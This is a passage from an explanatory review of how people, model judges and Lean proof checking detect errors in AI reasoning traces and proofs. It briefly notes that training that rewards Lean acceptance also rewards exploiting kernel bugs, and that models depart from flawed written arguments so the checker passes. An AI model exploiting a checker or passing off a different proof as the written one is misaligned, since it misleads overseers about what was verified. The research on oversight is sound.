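Readers seem to have judged answers partly by how convincing the trace felt. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they rated the trace helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer, but only 35.6% when they rated it unhelpful. Their judgements were right 55.8% of the time in the first group and 66.7% in the second. Most answers in the second group were wrong, so a trace that the reader couldn't follow may have been a useful warning.

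### Help from a model critic

An argument against the answer is a simple form of help from a critic, and the result above is mildly encouraging. However, none of these experiments tested whether a critic helps people judge individual steps. The closest evidence on what happens when such help is wrong comes from *AI Knows Best?* (2025), in which people made judgements about tutoring, some of them with suggestions from an AI system.

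When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions made the same mistakes significantly more often than people who didn't. Written reasoning from the AI made this over-reliance worse, while highlighting the relevant text had no notable effect. When the AI provided both highlighting and reasoning, tutors, who had more experience, over-relied on it less than participants recruited online (average rates of 0.72 and 0.84), but the two groups did not differ significantly when it provided only reasoning.

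*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool that marks suspicious steps for people reading traces of dozens to more than a hundred steps. ReasonDiag divides a trace into sentences and uses a language model to identify which earlier sentences each one relies on. It then searches the web for evidence about factual claims and translates the logical steps into a form that a solver can check. The display marks suspected errors in red and draws arcs to the later steps that depend on them.

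The automatic checks found 80.1% of the wrong sentences in 13 expert-labelled traces, but only 30.6% of the sentences they flagged were wrong. At those rates, in a trace with ten wrong sentences, the checks would flag about eight of them, along with about 18 correct ones. Simply asking GPT-5 to judge each sentence gave fewer false flags but found only 65.8% of the errors. Chen and colleagues prefer the higher catch rate because a reader can examine a false flag and dismiss it, but may not notice an unflagged error. That argument assumes readers can tell when the tool is wrong, and the tutoring experiment suggests that people often can't.

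Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. One of them, a mathematics student, used it on a 97-step calculation and traced the wrong answer back to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from a digit without reducing it. The study had no comparison group and did not report how accurately participants judged the traces, so the tool's effect on accuracy is unknown. The high rating is weak evidence that the tool helps, since Schröppel's participants gained little from a format they rated highly.

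A critic would be most useful if it noticed errors that people miss. In *The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026), human raters identified none of 15 unfaithful debate records, while six language models identified an average of six and the best model identified nine. In these records, copies of a language model had argued about whether a factual claim was true. "Unfaithful" meant that the evidence they had been given did not support their reasoning, not that the written steps had failed to produce the answer.

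The result deserves little weight. Shin selected the 15 records because his theorem implied that they would be unfaithful. But the theorem shows only that when debaters see nothing but each other's messages, information about the evidence does not grow on average from one round to the next. Any particular record could still be faithful. The comparison also included no records known to be faithful, so nobody knows how often the models would have raised false alarms. A model that called 40% of all records unfaithful at random would also average six out of 15.

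The human ratings were too inconsistent to be a good baseline either. Agreement among the raters was close to chance. In one group of ten raters, one marked 5% of the items as containing an unsupported claim and another marked all of them. Because the raters disagreed this much, their score of zero depends heavily on how their answers were combined.

### Predicting which steps influenced others

People did far worse when Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked them which parts of a trace had influenced a later sentence. The researchers used traces from two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, on grade-school problems that both models solved. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the new sentence clearly differed in meaning, they counted the deleted one as an influence.

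They then gave 80 online participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed a target sentence and four earlier ones, exactly one of which would change the target if removed. Participants were asked to pick that sentence, and were shown what the target would change into.

On average, participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%. Agreement among participants was a poor sign that they were right. On half of the questions, at least 50% of them chose the same answer, but that answer was right only about 40% of the time (42% in the paper's abstract).

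In one question, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence states that each sprint is 60 metres. The correct choice was a filler sentence about breaking the problem down. Without it, the model started planning its solution instead of stating the distance. A reader would naturally choose the earlier sentence that gives the distance, but removing that sentence had no such effect, presumably because the distance was still in the problem statement.

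Levy and colleagues' test measures a different skill from spotting an error. To check the statement that each sprint is 60 metres, a reader only has to compare it with the problem, and doesn't need to know what led the model to write it. Someone could do this perfectly and still fail the test, and a perfect score on the test wouldn't show that a person could recognise a false statement.

The test also uses a narrow definition of influence. If two sentences contain the same fact, deleting either may change nothing, even if the model uses that fact. A sentence can also count as an influence when deleting it changes only the order in which the model writes things, not the mathematics. The low scores are good evidence that people can't identify these influences by reading, but they don't show that people misunderstand the argument. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces but only 20.9%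 on Qwen's. The Qwen score is worse than guessing, which suggests that the plausible choices there were systematically wrong.

### Why the results vary so much

The table compares five experiments, using the version of each in which readers saw ordinary reasoning text. The percentages measure different things, so the order is only a rough guide to difficulty.

| Experiment | Material | Errors | What readers had to decide | Correct (%) |
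|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | Arithmetic and logic, about four steps | Planted | Which step is wrong | 95.5 |
| Zhou and colleagues | School mathematics, four to seven steps | Planted | Whether the solution is right and, if not, where it fails | 73.5 |
| Schröppel | School mathematics | The model's own | Whether the answer is right | 68 |
| Palod and colleagues | Engineering entrance exam, full trace | The model's own | Whether the answer is right | 60.4 |
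| Levy and colleagues | School mathematics | None needed | Which sentence influenced another | 29 |

The clearest evidence on expertise comes from a comparison within one experiment by Palod and colleagues. Before seeing each answer, readers said whether they already knew the solution. Without an explanation, they judged 80% of the answers correctly when they said they knew it, and 47% when they were unsure or could not solve the problem. Readers who can solve a problem have their own answer to compare with the model's. Without that, they must rely on the reasoning, and seeing traces raised accuracy in this group only to 59%.

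Real mistakes may be harder to find than planted ones partly because they occur in harder problems. Llama 3.3 70B solves about 95% of the grade-school problems that Schröppel used, so its wrong answers come from the few that are difficult for it, and people may find the same problems confusing. A researcher can plant an error in any solution, including one to an easy problem. The type of error also matters. Lim and colleagues planted only errors that a reader could find in a particular line, while Zhou and colleagues included missing steps, a kind of fault that most of Park and colleagues' readers overlooked.

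The effect of length is harder to judge because none of these experiments varied length alone. Before building ReasonDiag, Chen and colleagues asked nine experienced users to diagnose errors in a long trace. The users complained that it was repetitive, and several could not connect its conclusions to its premises once the model began revising earlier steps. The traces Chen and colleagues later used to test their automatic checks averaged 156 sentences, roughly forty times as many units as the traces on which readers located 95.5% of errors.

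More time might help, but there is little evidence on this. Levy and colleagues found no link between the time people spent on a question and whether they answered it correctly, and in Zhou and colleagues' study the most accurate group was also the fastest. Both studies compared people who read short material at their own pace. Palod and colleagues expected participants to judge eight exam answers in about 20 minutes, while the experts who labelled Hard2Verify spent an average of 90 minutes on one solution, longer than any experiment here gave ordinary readers.

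All the experiments that tested error-finding told people to look for errors, and most included far more errors than a current model would make on such easy problems. Someone who reads a trace only to get an answer has less reason to be suspicious, so people probably catch a smaller share of errors in everyday use than in these experiments.

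## How often qualified reviewers agree about a step

Tests of auditors usually treat experts' labels as the truth, so an auditor loses credit whenever it is right and the label is wrong. Suppose that 5 of 100 steps are wrong, and that an expert rejects 4 of them along with 2 correct steps. The expert has judged 97 steps correctly, but an auditor that makes no mistakes would reject only 4 of the 6 steps the expert rejected. It would appear to catch 67% of the errors, while an auditor that repeated all three of the expert's mistakes would appear to catch 100%.

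Researchers rarely have anything more reliable to check experts against, so they measure how often experts agree. If two experts disagree on 10% of their yes-or-no verdicts, and every question has a definite answer, their error rates must average at least 5%. But even perfect agreement doesn't guarantee that they are right, because both may have made the same mistakes.

### Kappa and rare errors

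Raw agreement is the share of steps on which two reviewers give the same verdict. It can be high by luck when nearly every step is correct. Two reviewers who each accepted 97% of steps at random would agree on about 94% of them. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each reviewer kept the same overall acceptance rate but assigned verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. The table shows the calculation for two sets of 100 steps.

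| | Mostly correct steps | Evenly mixed steps |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers accept | 95 | 48 |
| Both reviewers reject | 1 | 48 |
| Reviewers split (two each way) | 4 | 4 |
| Raw agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 94.2% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.31 | 0.92 |

In the first set, each reviewer accepts 97 steps and rejects 3, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.97² + 0.03², or 0.942. Kappa is then (0.96 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942), or 0.31. In the second set, each reviewer accepts half the steps, so p_e is 0.5. The reviewers again disagree on four steps, but kappa is 0.92.

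The low kappa reflects real disagreement about which steps are wrong. In the mostly correct set, the two reviewers rejected five steps between them but agreed on only one of these. If one reviewer's verdicts served as the labels, the other would have caught 33% of the errors, compared with 96% in the mixed set. But kappa is also unstable when errors are this rare. If both reviewers had rejected one more of those five steps, it would have been 0.56.

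### Agreement among mathematicians

Zheng and colleagues report how many annotators it took for three to agree on the first wrong step in each ProcessBench solution, or to agree that the solution had no wrong step. The table covers only the solutions kept in the benchmark.

| Source of problems | Correct solutions: first three annotators agreed (%) | Flawed solutions: first three annotators agreed (%) | Flawed solutions: five annotators needed (%) |
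|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 95.9 | 66.7 | 12.1 |
| MATH (competitions) | 91.9 | 59.4 | 16.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 85.0 | 52.8 | 23.1 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 80.1 | 47.8 | 26.6 |

Annotators agree less on harder problems. At every difficulty level, they also agree much less on flawed solutions than on correct ones, partly because two annotators who both reject a solution but blame different steps count as disagreeing. Three people choosing at random among ten labels would all agree only 1% of the time, so 47.8% agreement is far better than guessing.

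These figures exclude the roughly 30% of solutions that Zheng and colleagues discarded. With those included, the first three annotators agreed on only about 46% of solutions. All the annotators had passed a proficiency test.

Experts seem to disagree far more on some solutions than on others. If each annotator had the same chance of choosing the most popular label on every solution, that chance would have to be about 77% for three annotators to agree 46% of the time. A panel of up to five would then fail to produce three matching labels for only about 8% of solutions, but the actual discard rate was nearly four times as high.

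### Agreement in computer science and law

In *FORMALTCS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five experts in theoretical computer science prepared a benchmark from 143 research papers and cross-checked some of one another's work. Two experts agreed 86% of the time on a one-sentence summary of a paper's main result, 90% on a full statement of the theorem in ordinary language, and 93% on a formal proof.

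Wang and colleagues report no kappa, so the three percentages are hard to compare. Two people writing summaries independently will almost never match by chance, so 86% agreement is impressive if the standard for a match was strict. Two experts judging whether a finished proof is acceptable are more likely to agree by chance. Experts had to make substantive corrections to 15% of model-drafted proofs. If each expert objected to proofs at that rate, 93% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.73. If each objected to only 5%, the same agreement would give a kappa of about 0.26.

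This effect was large in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-5.4 assessed freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The Court applies a four-step test: whether the state interfered with the right, whether the law allowed the interference, whether the aim was legitimate, and whether the interference was necessary in a democratic society. Three senior law students, supervised by an expert, marked whether each step was present in the model's assessment. Their agreement was 97%, but kappa was only 0.14.

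Raina and colleagues consider the agreement strong and attribute the low kappa to nearly every step being present. That is fair for the steps that were present, but the study provides almost no evidence that trained reviewers can agree that a step is missing. The published figures imply that only 13 of the three students' 720 verdicts were "missing", spread over 11 steps, and that no step was marked missing by all three. In nine of the 11 cases, only one student marked the step missing.

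*Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (Ai, He and Guo, 2026) tested whether models still reason soundly when they discard part of their memory of a long trace to save space. Two people independently labelled the reasoning in 50 outputs as fully correct or not. They agreed on 48 (96%), with a kappa of 0.92, the same figures as in the evenly mixed example. The sample deliberately included both sound and faulty reasoning, and the published figures imply a roughly even split.

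Most of the gap between 0.14 and 0.92 comes from the mix of cases, so it doesn't show that law students are worse at agreeing than the reviewers of mathematical and scientific reasoning. The sample of 50 outputs is also small, so 48 matches are compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 86% to 99%.

### Agreement between people and model judges

Ai and colleagues also compared one of their human reviewers with two language models on 400 outputs. The reviewer agreed with Claude Sonnet 4 on 94.6% of them and with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 95.0%, and the two models agreed with each other on 94.2%. Kappa was about 0.9 for each pair. On this material, a model and a person disagreed only slightly more often than two people did.

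Most of the disagreements were borderline. In one medical calculation, the model worked out a body mass index of 18.13 and called it normal, citing a normal range of 18.5 to 24.9. Claude accepted this reasoning, but the human reviewer rejected it because 18.13 is below the range. The mistake is obvious once pointed out, but it didn't affect the final answer, which was correct, so a reviewer who mainly asks whether a step matters could easily let it pass.

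A judge can also have high overall agreement with human reviewers and still accept too much faulty reasoning. In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the labels of a model judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with human labels on 500 traces. Each trace combined facts from several documents to answer a question, and the judge and the annotators applied the same four yes-or-no tests. The last two columns of the table treat the human labels as correct.

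| Test | Raw agreement (%) | Kappa | Judge's acceptance rate (%) | Judge's error catch rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer follows from the reasoning | 96.2 | 0.86 | 97.6 | 88.8 |
| Reasoning follows the stated plan | 94.2 | 0.81 | 96.6 | 83.9 |
| Cited documents support the claims | 91.6 | 0.75 | 95.7 | 76.9 |
| Reasoning cites only the documents it listed | 90.0 | 0.70 | 95.6 | 70.8 |

Agreement between the judge and people averaged 93%, but the judge passed nearly a quarter of the traces in which people found an unsupported claim. Agreement was lowest on the last test. Liu and colleagues call it the most ambiguous of the four, although it looks the most mechanical, since a program could compare the two lists of documents. They used two annotators but do not report how often the two agreed, so it is unclear how many of the mismatches are the judge's mistakes.

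In the law study, model judges agreed with one another more than the students did. The students and three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) rated how thoroughly GPT-5.4 had handled each step, from 1 to 5. Agreement, measured by alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that suits such ratings, was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the students. But each model's ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the models share a pattern of judgement that differs from people's, so their consistency doesn't make them a valid substitute for people.

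The students' ratings are too noisy to establish this, though it may be right. Their agreement had an alpha of only 0.09. At that level, a standard correction for unreliable ratings suggests that even an ideal judge would correlate at no more than about 0.5 with the average of three students, so GPT-5.5's 0.33 is respectable. The students also gave almost everything a 4 or 5, which leaves little variation for any judge to predict.

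The models matched the students more often on whether a step was present (96–98% of the time), but this is no evidence of skill. Two or more students marked a step as missing in only two of the 240 cases, so a judge that marked every step as present would have matched the majority 99% of the time.

### Keyword rules and model judges

Very different auditors can agree because they respond to the same words. In *AMLworld-Compact*, Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models whether transactions in synthetic banking data were part of a money-laundering scheme. They then audited 1,000 of the outputs with keyword rules and three model judges: Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro.

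Agreement among the four auditors, measured by kappa, was 0.90 on whether the trace named possible laundering patterns, 0.80 on whether it mentioned features of the transaction network, 0.73 on whether it reached the right conclusion, and 0.64 on whether it cited structural evidence for a pattern. By the usual conventions, all four values indicate substantial agreement or better.

The judges never saw the transactions. They had the trace, the model's prediction and the correct label, so they could tell whether a trace mentioned a hub account but not whether the account was really a hub. A slightly stricter version of the keyword rules passed 84.5% of traces that reached the correct verdict and 56.2% of those that reached the wrong one. In one wrong trace, a model used the proper vocabulary to describe a dominant hub, repeated amounts and tight timing, but called an innocent transaction suspicious.

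Nitarach and colleagues also had a language-technology researcher and two anti-money-laundering practitioners rate 28 separate traces. All three agreed on whether the trace mentioned network features in 27 of the 28 cases, yet kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was −0.01. Only one of the 84 verdicts was negative, so the agreement expected by chance was already 97.6%.

Their kappa was 0.10 on structural evidence, in this case because they applied different rules. When a trace wrongly cleared an illicit transaction, the researcher failed it on this check, while the practitioners gave credit for any structural evidence it cited. The researcher passed 54% of the traces, the senior practitioner 68% and the junior practitioner 96%. Clearer instructions might have removed this disagreement, but more careful reading would not have.

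### Mistakes that reviewers share

If two reviewers each miss 20% of wrong steps and their oversights are independent, 4% of wrong steps will get past both. If they overlook exactly the same steps, 20% will get past both, even though the reviewers agree perfectly. Agreement statistics therefore don't show whether reviewers are both right or both missing the same errors. Reviewers are more likely to miss the same errors if they have the same training or use the same reference solution.

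Because Zheng and colleagues knew the correct final answers, they could detect some mistakes that the annotators shared. In fewer than 1% of cases, three qualified annotators had agreed that a solution was correct even though its final answer was wrong, so all three must have missed an error. Most of these cases were olympiad-level problems.

Zheng and colleagues removed those solutions, but the check only works when the final answer is wrong. All 1,179 solutions that ProcessBench labels as correct have the right answer, so if the annotators overlooked a bad step in one of them, nothing else in the procedure would reveal it.

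### What deleting contested cases removes

Discarding contested solutions makes the remaining labels in ProcessBench more trustworthy, but a score on the benchmark then covers only the solutions that were kept. If a critic is right about 90% of those, its accuracy on the original collection could be anywhere from 63% to 93%, because its accuracy on the discarded 30% is unknown. If it were right about 60% of the discarded solutions, its overall accuracy would be 81%.

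The deletions probably also removed a larger share of the flawed solutions than of the correct ones, because flawed solutions needed more annotators and so were presumably more likely to end without agreement. Someone checking a new proof can't leave out the contested cases, because they don't know in advance whether experts would agree about that proof.

Barkallah and colleagues excluded research proofs from their benchmark if referees had disagreed about them, while Kong and colleagues kept only proofs on which a model gave inconsistent verdicts. Scores from benchmarks that select proofs so differently are not directly comparable, even when the problems are equally hard.

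Annotators also partly agree on some of the deleted cases. Suppose two annotators put the first error at step 3, two put it at step 5, and one finds no error. The rule deletes the solution because no label has three votes, even though four of the five annotators consider it flawed. A benchmark could keep that case for testing whether a critic rejects the solution and drop it only when testing whether the critic finds the right step. Publishing the individual votes would also let researchers test whether a critic is less confident when experts disagree, which would help users decide when to ask for another opinion.

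## What computational checkers establish about AI proofs

A program that applies fixed rules gives the same verdict every time it checks the same input, so it avoids the disagreements that experts have over individual steps. But it can check only what someone has put into a form it can read. A calculator can reject 12 × 15 = 170. A code interpreter can show what code returns, but only for inputs that someone has tried. An algebra system can expand a factorised polynomial and compare the result with the original. A proof assistant can check a claim about infinitely many cases, such as that the sum of two even numbers is always even.

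### How Lean checks a proof

About a century ago, the mathematician David Hilbert defined a formal proof as a list of statements where each statement B is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones, A and "A implies B". Nesterov (2026) observes in *Can AI truly prove anything?* that mathematicians accept this definition but don't write their papers that way, because spelling out every inference would take far too long. Lean, the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, makes such proofs practical by filling in much of the detail automatically.

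In Lean, a proof is an object with a label, called its type, that records which statement it proves. Suppose h is a proof that 12 is divisible by 4, and f turns any proof that 12 is divisible by 4 into a proof that 12 is even. Applying f to h then proves that 12 is even. Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final decision to accept or reject a proof, checks that h proves the statement f requires. If h proved that 12 is divisible by 3 instead, the kernel would reject the inference, even though 12 is even.

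A long proof consists of many such applications nested inside one another, and the kernel checks them all. People and models usually write commands called tactics, which search for these applications and pass the result to the kernel. A faulty tactic shouldn't produce a false theorem, because the kernel would reject its output. Users can also export a finished proof and check it with a separately written kernel (de Moura (2026), in *Lean*).

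If the kernel works as intended, any proof it accepts proves the formal statement. The kernel does not check whether the formal statement matches the claim in ordinary language, or whether the formal proof matches the argument in the trace.

### Four tests of a Lean proof

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, proposed four questions to ask before believing that Lean has confirmed a theorem. They appear in *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, a November 2026 post on his blog, the Xena Project.

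The first is whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. Buzzard gives a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Fermat's theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero. When a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides equal 0, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it because it is well-formed, although any attempt to prove it would fail.

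That failure would at least alert the user. A mistranslated statement that happens to be true is more dangerous. If the condition in the Lean version were a < 0, no natural number would satisfy it, so the theorem would apply to no numbers and Lean would accept a one-line proof of it. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* says of a set of OpenAI proofs that a person has to read the translation, because an error there may not cause any visible failure.

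Reading the statement can be a large job. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not yet in Mathlib, Lean's expert-reviewed library. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite groups. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated code define the objects in the theorem's statement, and Buzzard has not yet met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups.

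He thinks the strongest evidence for those definitions is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. The proof is good evidence that the definitions don't leave a real group off the list, because the theorem would then be false and no proof would exist. But if a definition let in extra groups, the theorem would only be weaker, and the system could still prove it.

Buzzard's next question is whether the code compiles. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days in August 2026. The proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib. Buzzard tried to compile it in a sandbox, since unfamiliar code could in theory delete his files, and quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and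 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled on it. Most mathematicians have no such machine, so they would have to rely on someone else's run.

The third question is whether the code proves the stated theorem from accepted assumptions. A file can compile without doing so, because Lean lets an author use the keyword "sorry" in place of a missing proof or add the desired conclusion as a new axiom. Anthropic reports that its proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. It also used comparator, a tool that compares the theorem in a submitted proof with a trusted version, to confirm that its statement matches Mathlib's. That rules out the mistake about zero, provided Mathlib's version is right.

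The last question is whether the code exploits a bug in the kernel. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies all four questions to 26 Lean files behind a website written by instances of a language model.

| Question | Result for the 26 files |
|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the informal one? | Thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files prove |
| Does the code compile? | Two files failed under the newest version of Lean |
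| Does it prove the theorem as stated? | Yes, but eight theorems used a standard axiom that the site had promised to avoid |
| Does it exploit a kernel bug? | Six kernels accepted all 26 files |

All the mistakes were in the website's descriptions or in the fit between old code and new software, not in the logic. Often a file proved a result about its own definition, while the page discussed the real thing the definition was meant to represent. The eight surprising axioms appeared because Lean changed how it finds routine facts, which did not change what any theorem means. The files are short and import no libraries, and the count of thirteen may be incomplete because AI agents compared the files with the pages. Even so, the results suggest that people should spend most of their own checking time on the statement.

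### Bugs in the kernel

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers. He had made it with help from an AI system. It contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and Lean's official kernel accepted it, but it was not a valid proof. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, reproduces the main passages of an account that de Moura published in August.

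The bug concerned definitions of new kinds of object in Lean. Such a definition can include a parameter that none of its parts uses. In some nested definitions, the kernel dropped unused parameters without checking them, so a nonsensical expression could pass.

De Moura describes this as a mistake in the program, not in the theory behind Lean. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger it, because Lean's front end checks the same expression before the kernel receives it. Kumar's file had to send the definition directly to the kernel. The developers pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report.

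The bug defeated some of the usual protections. According to Lean's release notes (2026), it worked even against comparator, the tool that the developers recommend for suspicious proofs. It also affected lean4lean, a second kernel whose treatment of these definitions was ported from the official one. Nanoda, an independent kernel, did check the neglected expression, but Kumar's file also passed a week-old version of nanoda by exploiting an unrelated bug that its developers had only just fixed. The file needed a separate bug in each kernel to pass both, so checking with independent kernels still helps if the user keeps them up to date. Two kernels that share code offer less protection because they can contain the same bug.

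Other bugs turned up that summer. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. It didn't affect comparator, and Lean fixed it on 22 July. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* records another, in which the official kernel could treat two different expressions as equal because they shared the same short code. Kernels that independently did the relevant work rejected the false proof. Lean later fixed a memory fault that an attacker could have exploited on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory.

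Someone trying to write a valid proof is very unlikely to stumble on any of these bugs. But training that rewards a model whenever Lean accepts its output also rewards exploiting them, and Lean's manual recommends checking unreviewed AI-generated proofs as carefully as malicious ones. So the zero error rate that some auditing schemes assume for software is slightly optimistic. Still, it is easier to misstate a theorem, for example by forgetting the case where a number is zero, than to write the very specific code needed to exploit a kernel.

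### OpenAI's 722 papers

The largest test of these methods so far began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all written by an unreleased model. Buzzard estimated that about 45% came with some Lean code. OpenAI warned in the release that results without formal proofs might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*).

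OpenAI withdrew three papers a day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two depended on a construction from that paper. None of the three had Lean code.

The withdrawals are only weak evidence that formalization works. A Lean proof of the false argument could not have compiled, but all three withdrawals came from a single error. Because about 55% of the papers lacked Lean code, that error had a better than even chance of falling among them even if the code offered no protection. The release would be much stronger evidence if experts had searched both groups equally carefully and counted the mistakes. By 8 October OpenAI had also revised more than a dozen manuscripts, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026).

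A paper can come with Lean code that doesn't prove its main theorem. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them (13%), the code doesn't even state the main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement but not the headline result. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and he suspects it published some formalizations before they were finished.

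The available counts don't quite agree. Signal Desk reports OpenAI's figure as 300 formalized main results among the 719 remaining manuscripts, or about 42%. If Buzzard is right about the 38, the number should be closer to 250. Some of the difference may come from counting papers, theorems and problems separately. For a reader interested in one paper, the statement in its Lean file matters more than any of these totals.

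Buzzard also stresses that, for many of these papers, nobody has yet asked all four questions. He has no reason to expect failures, and the work is open to anyone.

### When the checked proof is not the written proof

If a Lean proof passes all four tests, the theorem is true, but the argument in the manuscript may still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a school-level theorem: p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. In their deliberately flawed proof, they factor p as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and state that both factors are nonnegative.

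Neither claim is correct. At x = 0 the supposed factorisation gives −1, while p(0) is 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), whose factors are nonnegative in this range. When Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write the flawed proof in Lean, it produced a valid proof with the correct factors. Lean correctly accepted this proof, since the theorem is true. But anyone who treated this as a check of the written proof would have accepted a wrong step. An algebra system would have caught the error immediately.

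This happens because the model stops when Lean accepts a proof. The model starts with a formal statement and a written proof, drafts a Lean proof using the written one as a guide, and revises it until Lean accepts a version. Lean checks whether that version proves the statement, but nothing checks whether it follows the original argument. If the original is wrong, the model can succeed only by departing from it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes the same order of work for a smaller set of ten results. People prepared the manuscripts with the model, which then formalized the arguments.

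Bastounis and colleagues found similar departures in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. One lemma in OpenAI's paper reverses an operation similar to differentiation and bounds the first m derivatives of the result. The paper's bound uses the first m + 4 derivatives of the input, but the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it proves less.

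The paper's version still seems right. Its proof splits the input into waves of frequency k. Four extra derivatives shrink each wave's contribution by a factor of about |k|⁴, and reversing the operation multiplies it by a factor of |k|. This leaves terms of size 1/|k|³, whose sum is finite in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses a general result that requires terms of size 1/|k|⁴, so it needs one more derivative. A mathematician can check the paper's derivative count in a few lines, but Lean has not checked it.

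Another bound differs more from the paper's. The paper controls a term involving pressure by citing a published theorem about a particular transform. The Lean proof instead uses an easier fact about the same transform, which adds an extra quantity to the bound. The resulting bound is hard to compare with the paper's, but it is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment, while the paper's can fail at a negligible set of times. The model may have chosen this route because the easier fact took less work to formalize.

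Neither mismatch is evidence of an error in the paper, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim to have found one. OpenAI describes its repository as formalizing the results in the paper, which is a weaker claim than formalizing every argument. Bastounis and colleagues are right that the written proof still needs ordinary peer review. A formal proof rules out every error in the manuscript that would make the theorem false, but the manuscript could still reach a true theorem through a wrong step.

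Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can always resolve the ambiguities in mathematical writing, which a faithful translation requires. They show that this is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop), which no computer can solve in general. Because the result concerns all possible texts, people can still compare a particular lemma with its Lean version, as Bastounis and colleagues did. ChatGPT took just over three minutes to describe each of the two mismatches, but confirming them by hand was slow and delicate.

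Translating the Lean proof back into English wouldn't avoid the problem, because someone would have to confirm that the translation matches the Lean proof and that its reasoning matches the original's.

### Checking ordinary traces one step at a time

A translation is less likely to stray from the original if it covers only one step. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to ordinary solutions to school and college problems. GPT-4o turns each step into a small Lean theorem. If a step rewrites an inequality, for example, the old inequality becomes the assumption and the new one the conclusion. A second model then has up to sixteen attempts to prove the theorem. The method can test claims that a short calculation can't, such as the rule that a number is divisible by three exactly when the sum of its digits is.

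One system translated 72.2% of 43,652 steps into Lean. Liu, Yuan and colleagues estimated that 80.9% of the translations were faithful, and the prover proved 81.2% of the translated statements. If these rates were independent, about 47% of all steps would be both faithfully translated and proved. Some of the remaining steps only repeat or summarise earlier material and need no check. Steps in geometry and combinatorics are harder to express in Lean, and the prover succeeded least often in geometry, at 72.3%.

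A proof can fail even when the step is correct, because GPT-4o may have mistranslated the step into a false statement or the prover may have run out of attempts. A successful proof is better evidence, but GPT-4o may have corrected an error while translating the step, as ChatGPT did with the polynomial.

Because single verdicts are so noisy, Safe judges a solution by all its steps together rather than rejecting it for one failed step. It gives each step one of four labels (no check needed, translation failed, proved, or translated but not proved), and a very small neural network predicts from the sequence of labels whether the final answer is right. When the model Llama 3.1 wrote five solutions to each competition problem, choosing among them by this prediction gave a correct answer 55.1% of the time. Math-Shepherd's scorer, which reads the text of the solutions, reached 58.1%, and a combination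 of the two reached 60.0%. So the formal labels add some information that the scorer lacks, but at four to eight times the number of model calls. These percentages measure how often the chosen final answer was correct, not how well the methods detect wrong steps.

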